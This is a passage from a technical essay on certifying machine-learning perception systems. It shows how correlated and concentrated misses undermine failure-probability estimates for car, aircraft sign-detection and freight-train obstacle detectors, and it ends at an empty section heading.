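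Such differences can affect the error rate as well as the wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four language models with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and group size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across combinations with 16-bit numbers, but did not vary with 32-bit numbers. This model writes out long chains of reasoning, and a different token early on can change everything after it, whereas an image classifier makes only one decision per image. A language model's error rate measured on one computer may therefore be too high or too low for another.

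### Misses in successive video frames

Misclassifications that recur on similar inputs are less likely to be independent. Successive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss him in the next.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. A laser-based detector following a distant car lost it for three time steps in a row, then found it again. Motro and Ghosh think the likely reasons were the car's distance and its laser-absorbing black surface, neither of which changes much in three time steps.

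They calculate how these misses would affect the tracker, the program that combines detections over time and estimates whether each object exists. Suppose the tracker puts the probability that a car exists at 99.9 per cent, and the detector misses a real car 5 per cent of the time. If misses are independent, the detector has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing a real car three times in a row. A tracker that assumes independence would therefore lower its estimate to 11 per cent after three misses, even though the car was there throughout. A tracker that allows for misses that persist would lower it only to 87.5 per cent.

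This calculation uses illustrative values, and the improvement on real data was modest. Motro and Ghosh tested their tracker on recordings with 281 vehicles. Allowing for persistent misses raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. They suggest that few unexplained misses remained with the strong detector, partly because the tracker already allowed for cars hidden behind other objects. The experiment shows that misses can persist, but not how long they usually last.

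#### Models of persistent misses

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated such misses with a two-state Markov chain. The detector either reports the object or doesn't, and the chance of switching depends only on the current state. The chain has two parameters, the share of time the object goes unreported and the average time before the state changes. They connected this model to driving software in a simulator, where the car followed another vehicle towards a red light. They tried average durations of up to 10 seconds and ran each test at least 30 times. They chose these values to explore how the car would react, so the results don't show how real detectors behave.

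Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later developed the same idea in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*. They model missed detections as a continuous-time Markov chain and derive conditions under which a car's automatic distance control stays stable. Their proof takes the chain's switching rates as given, so an engineer would have to measure them to apply it to a particular car.

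How long a run of misses lasts can matter far more than the average miss rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. The next table gives the probability of missing the vehicle in 14 given consecutive frames for four detectors, each of which misses it in 5 per cent of frames on average. If *s* is the chance that another miss follows a miss, this probability is 0.05 × *s*¹³, and the average run lasts 1/(1 − *s*) frames.

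| Average run of misses | *s* | Probability of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 frames (independent misses) | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 2 frames | 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 frames | 0.8 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 frames | 0.9 | 1 × 10⁻² |

The crash will practically never happen if misses are independent, but its probability is about 1 in 360 if a run of misses lasts five frames on average. The chain is a simplification, because a real detector usually finds a vehicle more easily as the car gets closer. But even an average run of two frames makes the crash ten trillion times more likely than if misses were independent.

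The per-frame error rate alone therefore can't give the probability of the dangerous event. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for building a safety case for a car's perception system, deals with this by defining the hazard as a sequence of errors. For example, a car might repeatedly misjudge the position of an oncoming vehicle, miscalculate the vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it. Engineers then write a formula that puts an upper bound on the probability of the sequence in terms of the errors in single frames. They may need a different formula for each driving condition, because the condition can change how the errors are related.

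#### Fewer independent tests than images

Correlated frames also weaken the evidence from a test. The stop-sign test accepts up to 148 misses in 100,000 images (about 0.15 per cent) as evidence of a miss rate below 0.002, but it assumes the images are independent. Suppose a team instead filmed 10,000 signs and took ten frames of each, and the classifier always gave the same answer for all ten. The test would then contain only 10,000 independent results, and the classifier could miss at most 5 signs (0.05 per cent) to support the same claim. A classifier that missed 10 signs would have 100 missed images, which is under the original limit of 148, although the evidence is too weak for the claim.

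The estimated miss rate is unbiased in this example, since 10 signs in 10,000 and 100 images in 100,000 are the same proportion, but the team is too confident in it. An engineer who counts every missed frame as a separate failure errs in the other direction. If misses come in runs of ten, 100 missed frames are only 10 incidents, so an hourly failure rate based on frames is ten times too high. Ignoring correlation can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on whether the engineer is calculating the chance of a long run or counting incidents. The same choice affects how accurate an aircraft's vision system has to be, as the next section shows.

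### Errors that gather in groups

Misses can also concentrate on one kind of input, even when inputs arrive independently. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the network was much better at recognising these patients. Given a random patient with a collapsed lung and a random patient without one, the chance that the network ranked the first as more suspicious was 0.94 if that patient had a drain and 0.77 if not.

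The overall figure of 0.87 isn't accurate for patients with drains or for those without. A hospital would mainly use the network to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed yet, and those patients have no drain, so the overall figure overstates how well the network would work for them. Nobody had labelled the drains in the original data, so the researchers had to look at the images to find the problem.

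If a test sample has the same mix of groups as the demands in use, concentrated failures don't bias the estimate of the overall failure probability, but they do change who bears the risk. Suppose 100,000 pedestrians each cross in front of the car 100 times, and detectors A and B each miss about 100,000 of these crossings. Detector B misses everyone equally often, so if its misses are independent, about 63,000 people go undetected at least once, typically once or twice. Detector A misses only wheelchair users, so the same 1,000 people go undetected every time they cross.

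Errors can be highly concentrated in particular inputs. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) studied a speech classifier that receives sound as a series of timed pulses, and found 5,157 timing changes that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On a different type of processor, 5,152 of those changes still caused an error, and the same 13 recordings were vulnerable. The study searched for harmful changes, so these counts don't measure how often the classifier fails in normal use. The close match between processors shows that the weakness belongs to particular recordings and isn't an accident of one processor.

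#### Finding the groups

Developers can divide a test by group only if they know the groups. When they don't, a small gap between a network's scores for its top two categories may be a sign of trouble. Rane chose the 200 training images with the smallest gaps for each original network and used them to check converted versions. For ResNet-50, the LiteRT conversion changed the answers for 51 of these images, compared with 10 in a random set of 200. The small-gap images detected all 40 conversions that changed at least 0.5 per cent of classifications in the full test. In one network, 84 per cent of the changes were among the tenth of images with the smallest gaps in the original.

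This identifies images on which the answer is fragile, which are not necessarily those on which it is wrong. It also worked less well when a conversion damaged the network badly, because the damaged version changed confident answers too. Sämann and colleagues note that networks sometimes give false answers with high confidence, and that modern ones tend to be overconfident. Detector A might report with high confidence that nobody is in front of the car when a wheelchair user is there, and a check for hesitation would miss such errors.

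### When the place or the time changes

A classifier's error rate can change even when researchers carefully try to reproduce the original test conditions. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. They took new photographs from the same source and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers had error rates 11 to 14 percentage points higher on the new set.

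Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that how much harder depended on how they used the judgements of the people who checked the labels. When they kept only the images on which those people agreed most, the drop in accuracy disappeared. The result shows that a choice few people would notice can raise the measured error rate by about half, not that classifiers fail whenever they are used outside the laboratory. If the stop-sign classifier's miss rate rose by the same factor, from 0.0015 to about 0.0023, it would exceed its limit of 0.002. The factor may not be the same for stop signs, but the classifier's miss rate is only a quarter below its limit, which is a small margin compared with the difference Recht and colleagues found.

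The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on both test sets, so the old test set was still a good way to choose between models. But a certifier needs the error rate itself, which was much less stable.

Cars also face changes that developers can list in advance. Sämann and colleagues mention weather, lighting, new car models, pedestrians' clothing and the camera itself. A different lens or mounting angle changes every image, even if the road and the network stay the same. A carmaker that moves a camera by a few centimetres for a new car model therefore can't assume the old failure rate still applies.

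Time has a similar effect. Kläs and colleagues expect the share of images from outside the tested conditions to rise with time. They would estimate this share from records of where a fleet has driven, the images it has collected and how often traffic signs have changed. Suppose the share starts at 0.0005, as in their stop-sign example, and rises by another 0.0005 each year, while the miss rate within the tested conditions stays at 0.0015. Since every image from outside those conditions counts as a miss, the total miss rate is approximately the sum of the two.

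| Year | Images from outside the tested conditions | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0030 |

The classifier barely meets its limit in the first year and exceeds it from then on, although its weights haven't changed. These figures are cautious because they assume it always fails on unfamiliar images, so the real failure probability may rise more slowly. It could even fall, for example if a city replaced faded signs with new ones of the same design. But developers test mainly on conditions they already know about, so most surprises are likely to raise the rate. A failure estimate that assumes a constant rate will therefore usually be too low, and the error will grow as the test data ages.

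Reinstalling the classifier doesn't restore its original miss rate the way a new relay would, so the team has to measure the rate again on new images. If the rate rises from 0.0015 to 0.00225, the team would find about 22 misses instead of 15 in 10,000 new images of stop signs, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 images it would find about 225 instead of 150, a clear difference. Checking for drift of this size therefore takes about as many labelled images as the original test, and the team has to repeat the check for as long as the car stays on the road.

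## Can a failure budget be turned into an accuracy requirement?

Certifiers often have to start from the failure probability that an aircraft or car can tolerate and work out how accurate its network must be. Ganesh Pai, who works for KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) for a network that warns pilots about No Entry signs at airports. He sets out each step of the calculation, and the required accuracy depends heavily on whether the network's misses are independent.

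### Numbers for hardware, levels for software

Civil aviation grades each possible failure by its worst effect. The grade determines how probable the failure may be and how rigorously developers must look for mistakes. The required rigour is expressed as a development assurance level, from A, the strictest, to E. The table takes its probabilities from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliners and other transport aeroplanes, and its levels from Schumann's slides, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*.

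| Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | no limit | E |

The same network can fall into different rows depending on how it is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann et al., 2023) considers three uses for a network that reads airport signs. The network needs level D if it only shows the signs to a pilot who is already looking out of the window. It needs level C if it can sound a warning or brake the aircraft, and level A or B if it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself.

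Engineers divide the permitted probability of failure among the parts of a system, much as the designer of the boiler trip did, but Pai explains that they give shares only to hardware. Software gets a level instead, because aviation's software guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities. The FAA likewise calls a design mistake an "error", which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Fault trees therefore normally include only hardware failures.

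Pai's fault tree includes an event for the network getting a sign wrong, which he describes as insufficient performance. He acknowledges that including this event departs from normal practice, and justifies it by arguing that a fixed network has a failure probability because its inputs vary. He follows normal practice in leaving out mistakes in the ordinary programs around the network, so the total does not include a programmer's mistake that stops the alert from sounding.

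### The budget for one sign

Pai adapts his example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A camera on the front of the aircraft films the taxiway, and a network looks for No Entry signs in each image. A simple program then decides whether the network has found a sign, and a controller alerts the crew. The full system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots remain the main safeguard, and the alert helps if they are distracted.

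For this reason the 2024 study classes a missing or false alert as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The FAA doesn't require manufacturers of transport aeroplanes to calculate a probability for minor failures, so Pai's example demonstrates a method on an easy target. If he had included the brakes, the failure might have been major, with a limit a hundred times lower.

Dmitriev and colleagues allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to signs that the network misses. They assume a four-hour flight, which makes this 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the limit for the whole alert. They also assume that an aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the budget for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai uses this as the budget for one taxi operation with one sign, which means the system may fail to recognise at most 1 sign in 5,000.

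### Six detections out of twelve

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes 12 images.

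The program confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it 7 times or more. Pai treats the images as independent trials with the same chance of a miss, *p*, which gives a binomial formula:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, *m*) × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵐ, added up for *m* = 7 to 12

Here *m* is the number of misses and C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose which *m* of the 12 images are missed. There are 792 ways to choose 7 images. If *p* is 0.1, each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, so the probability of exactly 7 misses is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the terms for 8 to 12 misses raises the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

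Requiring fewer detections lets a team use a less accurate network. The next table shows the miss rate at which the formula gives exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴. (Pai reads 0.087 and 0.177 from a graph for the first and last rows, slightly higher than the exact solutions.)

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.173 |

Pai chooses 6 detections and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which leaves some margin below 0.124. The miss rate is the network's generalisation error on images that contain a sign, so this is also an accuracy requirement in machine learning terms. In testing, the network must detect the sign in at least 90 per cent of such images.

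A network that misses one image in ten can be good enough for an aircraft if its misses are independent. With 12 images of each sign, only 1 sign in 20,000 would then go unconfirmed.

The 2024 study had set a looser requirement, with 5 detections needed and a miss rate of 0.19 allowed. It used the Poisson distribution, a choice Pai considers weakly justified. For the same values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget for one sign.

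Pai also limits the share of misses in any one sequence of 12 images. He takes the average number of misses, 1.2, adds one standard deviation, 1.04, and divides by 12 to get 0.187, which allows at most 2 misses per sequence. But a network that misses exactly 10 per cent of images, independently, will miss 3 or more in about 11 per cent of sequences. If the limit is applied strictly to every sequence, a network could fail it while meeting all the other requirements, so it works better as a warning sign than as a pass mark.

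These requirements apply only when a sign is present. If the program needed 5 detections instead of 6, it would miss fewer signs but probably raise more false alarms, which the formula doesn't count. Pai plans to include false alarms later and admits that his current requirements are too optimistic.

The method also needs a clear line between right and wrong answers, which is harder to draw when a network estimates a quantity such as a distance. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of Leonardo, proposes an "exceedance rate" for such networks, based on how often the output exceeds an acceptable threshold.

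### The number of test images

The team has to estimate the true miss rate from a test. Pai wants a network that passes the test with a measured rate of 0.1 to have a true rate safely below 0.124. He therefore allows the measured and true rates to differ by at most 0.012, half the gap between those figures. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a larger difference in a test of *n* independent images to 2e^(−2*n* × 0.012²). Pai sets this probability at 0.001 and solves for *n*, which gives 26,393 images.

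The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it requires more images than the team needs. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative, which would require about 7,000 images. He chose 0.001 to roughly match the safety objective, but 0.001 is the chance that the test misleads the team, like γ in Braband and Schäbe's example, whereas the safety objective limits how often aircraft pass a sign without an alert.

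Both sample sizes assume independent images. As with the filmed stop signs, 12 images from one approach may be worth little more than one.

### When the same sign is missed again and again

The 12 images of a sign, like successive frames from a car's camera, are unlikely to be independent. If the sign is dirty, half hidden by a parked vehicle or in front of a bright sky in the first image, it probably still is in the last.

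Weather and daylight are unlikely to change during a single approach, so they affect every image from that approach in the same way. Dmitriev and colleagues list the conditions that their 2023 data had to cover, including fair weather, rain, snow and fog, and four times of day.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, describes a similar camera network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line of the runway. Its developers trained it on simulated images from mornings, afternoons, overcast days and nights together. Its average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night, so every image from a night landing has a higher expected error. These are errors of measurement, so they don't show how often a detector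 would miss a sign, but they do show that a condition that lasts a whole landing can affect all its images at once.

To see the effect on Pai's result, suppose 1 per cent of No Entry signs have a feature that makes the network miss them in every image, and the average miss rate over all signs is still 0.1. The network then misses the other signs in about 9 per cent of images. If those misses are independent, the program almost always confirms these signs. But it never confirms the 1 per cent with the feature, so its failure probability is about 0.01, fifty times the budget.

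This can happen even if the network doesn't miss any sign completely. Suppose 5 per cent of approaches take place in fog, and the network misses half of the images in fog and 7.9 per cent of the others. The average miss rate is again 0.1. In fog, the chance of at least 7 misses in 12 images is 39 per cent, even if misses in fog are independent of each other. Fog alone therefore contributes 0.05 × 0.39, or about 0.019, to the failure probability.

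The five detectors in the next table each miss 10 per cent of images on average, so each would satisfy Pai's requirement for single images.

| How the misses occur | Chance of not confirming a sign | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| 1% of signs always missed, other misses independent | 0.010 | 50 times |
| Half of images missed in fog, 7.9% otherwise | 0.019 | 97 times |
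| 10% of signs missed in every image | 0.10 | 500 times |
| 17% of signs missed in exactly 7 images, the rest never | 0.17 | 860 times |

The last row is the worst possible case, because each failure involves only the minimum number of misses. It isn't realistic, but the second and third rows are plausible, and a team that measured only the average miss rate couldn't tell them from the first. If misses on all other signs are independent, the network can meet its budget only if fewer than about 1 in 6,700 signs are undetectable.

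The FAA is stricter about this in hardware, where it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show they are independent. If an alert failed only when 7 of 12 relays had failed, its designer would have to justify treating the relays as independent before multiplying their failure probabilities. By analogy, a manufacturer that can't show the 12 images are independent should treat the misses of one sign as one failure.

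### Pai's defence

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, which violates the independence assumption. He argues that this doesn't invalidate his requirements, because he uses the assumption only to set them. When the team later checks whether the network meets them, it must use correlated data and must not rely on the binomial model.

He also argues that the assumption is reasonable for setting requirements. At best, the network detects every sign, and at worst it consistently misses them. Random misses lie between the two, so he considers requirements based on them the minimum needed. He concludes that the requirements meet the budget "by construction", and that any network verified to meet them will also meet the budget.

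Whether that conclusion is right depends on which requirements he means. One limits the chance of not confirming a sign to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. This is the budget itself, so a network that meets the requirement also meets the budget. Another, which he derived from the binomial formula, limits the miss rate per image to 0.1. A network that meets only this requirement may fail fifty or a hundred times more often than the budget allows, as the examples with hidden signs and fog show. These examples lie between random misses and consistent failure, so the argument about best and worst cases doesn't rule them out.

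Safety therefore depends mainly on Pai's instruction to test all the requirements on realistic sequences. A team that follows it will probably notice that the program misses too many signs in fog. The optimistic derivation will have wasted time and money, but it won't have put an unsafe network into service. If the team tests only single images, perhaps because 26,393 labelled photographs are easier to collect than thousands of filmed approaches, it won't notice the mistake.

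A good network can also fail the requirement for single images. Suppose a network can't read a sign in the first 4 of the 12 images, because the sign is still too far away, but always detects it in the other 8. The network misses 33 per cent of images, over three times Pai's limit, yet the program confirms every sign.

Pai also recognises that the miss rate may change if the mix of inputs changes. He suggests describing the operating conditions carefully and applying a failure probability only for a period in which the mix should be stable. This addresses changes over the years, but images from the same approach can be correlated even if the mix never changes.

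### Ways to show that the budget is met

A team can set a valid limit on the per-image miss rate *p* without assuming that misses are independent, but that limit is much stricter. Each unconfirmed sign has at least 7 misses, so if a fraction *q* of signs go unconfirmed, the average number of misses per sign is at least 7*q*. That average is 12*p*, so *q* can't be greater than 12*p*/7. To keep *q* below 2 × 10⁻⁴ however the misses are arranged, *p* must be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 miss in 8,600 images. The limit from the binomial formula is 1 in 8.

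This limit is too strict for most detectors because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of misses. To use a limit between 0.00012 and 0.124, a team would have to know how the misses are related. It could start by measuring the miss rate separately for each condition in a list like Dmitriev and colleagues', and by counting how often misses persist within an approach. But the 1 sign in 6,700 that would use up the budget may not meet any condition that anyone has listed.

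The more direct method is to test whole approaches and count the signs that the program fails to confirm. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, a team needs about 15,000 independent approaches without a single failure. Even a network with a true failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, would fail this test about half the time.

This test may need no more filming than the one for single images. The safest way to collect 26,393 independent images is to take one from each of 26,393 approaches. If the team kept all 12 images from each approach, it could run the complete program on them. If at most 1 sign went unconfirmed, the team could be 95 per cent confident that the system meets its budget, however correlated the images within an approach are.

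The approaches also have to be independent and typical of how the network will be used. From thousands of approaches to the same few dozen signs, we would learn how well the network reads those signs, but much less about how it reads signs at other airports. Dmitriev and colleagues used flight simulators to produce the images for their 2023 study, which makes it easy to vary the weather, but somebody then has to show that the simulated misses resemble real ones.

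Stricter targets make the gap between the two kinds of evidence much wider. Paul and colleagues treat their runway alignment system as level A because its failure could be catastrophic. If a team applied Pai's formula to the sign detector with a budget of 10⁻⁹ per sign, it could accept a network that misses 1 image in 50, and a few thousand independent images could confirm that miss rate. Testing the same budget directly would take about 3 billion approaches to a sign without a failure. Nearly all of the claimed safety would come from the assumption that the misses are independent, which Pai says does not hold for the images.

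## May the error rates of redundant detectors be multiplied?

Pai's alert gives one network 12 chances to recognise each sign. Designers can also install several different detectors and stop the vehicle if any of them reports an obstacle. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that they all miss the same obstacle is the product of their separate miss rates, so a few mediocre detectors could together miss very few obstacles. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) apply this reasoning to driverless freight trains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* and conclude that cameras alone could meet the safety target, even if each detector misses 1 obstacle in 25.

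### Six detectors on one train

The trains would run at up to 120 kilometres per hour on ordinary European lines, with no staff on board. Signalling keeps other trains out of the way, but a car can still stall on a level crossing. The dangerous failure is reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle on it. Gleirscher and colleagues allow at most 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, the limit for SIL 3, because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train. They cite an article by Braband and two colleagues to support the view that this function would need SIL 3 at most.

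The detection system has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing without machine learning. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. In each module, a device called a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The three networks were trained differently, and the conventional programs differ too. Another voter brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track, so an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

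Gleirscher and colleagues modelled a module as a Markov chain that also includes faults in the cameras, the wiring and the voter. These faults mattered very little, and a module's failure probability was practically the product of its two channels' miss rates. With a miss rate of 0.04 for each channel, that product is 0.0016. They assumed that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice in 24 hours. The failure rate for three modules is therefore 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

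| Detectors | Chance of missing an obstacle | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 12.5 days |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 months |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 530 years |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 330,000 years |

Gleirscher and colleagues give a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, which doesn't follow from their figures. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a later report by an overlapping group, corrects it to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mistake doesn't affect the result for three modules, which uses 0.0016 directly.

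The result is almost 300 times better than the target. If the channels fail independently, each could miss 10 per cent of obstacles and the train would still meet its target, at 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

### The second voter and false alarms

The calculated rate is so low that failures of parts left out of the calculation would outnumber the failures it counts. The formula for three modules omits the second voter, which Gleirscher and colleagues assume has been developed to SIL 4. A SIL 4 function may have up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, about 30 times the 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ calculated for the detectors alone. The train would still meet its target. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that adding modules doesn't make the voter any safer, and suggest duplicating the voter too.

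The design also makes false alarms a serious problem, because any of the six channels can stop the train. In an example by Peleska and colleagues, a network processes ten images a second. Six channels at that speed would produce about 5.2 million outputs a day, so limiting false alarms to one a day would require each channel to report a nonexistent obstacle in only about 1 in 5 million images. A real train would probably wait for several detections before braking, but that would raise the miss rate.

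Peleska and colleagues want the train to continue when two of the three modules report a clear track. If each channel missed 4 per cent of obstacles, the train would have about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, roughly six times the limit. To meet the limit, each channel would have to miss no more than about 2.5 per cent of obstacles, and the channels would still have to fail independently.

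### Estimating a channel's miss rate

Gleirscher and colleagues assumed the miss rate of 0.04 rather than measuring it on trains. They inferred from published results that each kind of channel was likely to miss at least 2 per cent of obstacles, and chose a higher value. They also propose a test for measuring the rate.

The test begins by dividing images into equivalence classes that the network treats alike. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without changing the network's output at any point along the way. The engineers then draw random obstacle images from a large collection until they have at least one from every known class. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a person who gets a random coupon in each packet and wants a complete set. If an image belongs to class *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the average number of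 images needed is:

E(X) = ∫ (1 − Π (1 − e^(−*pᵢx*))) d*x*, integrated from 0 to infinity

The product Π covers all the classes. If a network had three classes, containing 50, 30 and 20 per cent of obstacle images, the engineers would need 6.7 images on average to see all three. If there were also a fourth class that the network always missed, containing 1 obstacle image in 1,000, they would need about 1,000.

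Gleirscher and colleagues use this difference to look for classes that nobody has noticed. They assume such a class exists, calculate how many images are needed to reveal it with high probability, and examine that many. In the example, about 6,900 images would have a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one from the fourth class. If none appears, the engineers can be 99.9 per cent confident that no unnoticed class is that common. The same reasoning allowed 299 detected wheelchair users to support a miss rate below 1 per cent.

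The test doesn't fit the risk calculation well. A channel that misses 4 per cent of obstacles would miss about 276 of the 6,900 images, so the engineers would never find the known classes complete. Gleirscher and colleagues would retrain the network if a substantial number of images fitted no class, but they don't explain how they would get a miss rate of 0.04 from a test for completeness.

#### The later version of the test

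Peleska and colleagues resolve this by counting classes of missed obstacles as well. They add up the probabilities of all known classes that the network misses, then add an allowance for undiscovered classes and a margin for statistical error. For example, if the known missed classes contain 3.5 per cent of obstacle images, and the allowance and margin are 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3.9 per cent. They assume the network misses everything in an undiscovered class. They also count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, such as recognising a hat only because of the face under it.

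They consider the coupon collector's formula "of lesser importance" for the undiscovered classes and use simulations instead, because simulations give an upper limit more easily.

They also consider counting misses in a random sample, and calculate that engineers need 367,702 images to be 99.9 per cent confident that the true miss rate is at most 0.001 above a measured rate of 0.04. But if the six channels are independent, a miss rate of 0.1 is good enough, so the estimate hardly needs to be precise. A few hundred images would show that a channel with a measured rate of 0.04 is below 0.1.

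Peleska and colleagues reject this simpler test for another reason. They argue that engineers can't show that their images are independent, because a network may treat obstacles that look different to people as alike. But independence depends on how the engineers collected the images, and a random sample from the operational profile gives a valid estimate even if the network treats many of the images alike. The objection is stronger when engineers choose the images by hand, because they may leave out kinds of obstacle that are difficult only for the network.

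Peleska and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. The digits represented obstacles, and images of white noise represented an empty track. The network missed 52 digits among 10,000 test images, or about 0.5 per cent, and they concluded that it would be suitable for a freight train's detection system. This shows that the calculations can be done for a small network, but recognising a digit is much easier than recognising a fallen tree at dusk.

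### Do different pixels mean independent errors?

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that two channels could make the same mistakes because they evaluate images in a similar way. To check this, engineers would map the pixels in each test image that were essential to the neural network's answer, and do the same for the conventional program. They would then use a χ² test, which compares how often each combination of results occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent. If the maps turned out to be related, the engineers would retrain the network or change its architecture. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently.

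This conclusion doesn't follow, because a map shows which parts of the image a channel used, not whether its output was correct. Suppose the network recognises cars by their wheels and the conventional program by the straight edge of the roof. Their maps would have little in common, but both channels might miss a dark car at dusk because it has low contrast everywhere.

Two good channels could also fail the test. If obstacles sometimes appear on the left of the image and sometimes on the right, both channels should rely on pixels on the side where the obstacle is. Their maps would then be strongly related, even if the channels never missed the same obstacle.

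The test is also hard to carry out. A map of a 640 by 480 image has 307,200 pixels, each marked or unmarked, so hardly any map would occur twice. The engineers would have to group the maps before counting them, and Gleirscher and colleagues don't say how. If the test showed no relation, that might only mean the engineers had used too few images.

#### The same poor light for every channel

Gleirscher and colleagues consider bad weather as a shared cause of failure. In dense fog, a camera sends nearly identical images without clear shapes, and in snow or a sandstorm it sends something like white noise. They expect at least one of the two channels to detect this and stop the train, so they require the channels to fail independently only in the remaining conditions.

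Those conditions still include dusk, low sun and light rain, when a camera sends a usable image but obstacles are harder to see. Suppose 5 per cent of obstacles appear in poor light, where each channel misses 42 per cent of them, and the rest appear in good light, where each channel misses 2 per cent. Each channel's average miss rate is still 0.04. Suppose also that the channels fail independently within each kind of light. The next table compares this with the original assumption.

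| | Independent in all conditions | Independent within each kind of light |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One module misses it | 0.0016 | 0.0092 |
| All three modules miss it | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The train now has 230 times as many dangerous failures as the target allows, although no channel has become worse on average. The channels are not connected, but they tend to fail together because they all view the same obstacle in the same light.

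Different kinds of sensor should have fewer difficulties in common. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, to reduce the failure rate. If a radar module that misses 0.16% of obstacles in any light replaced one of the three camera modules, the rate in this example would fall to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is still twice the target, but about a 110th of the rate with three camera modules. The calculation assumes that the cameras don't share the radar's weaknesses.

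### One shared failure in a hundred

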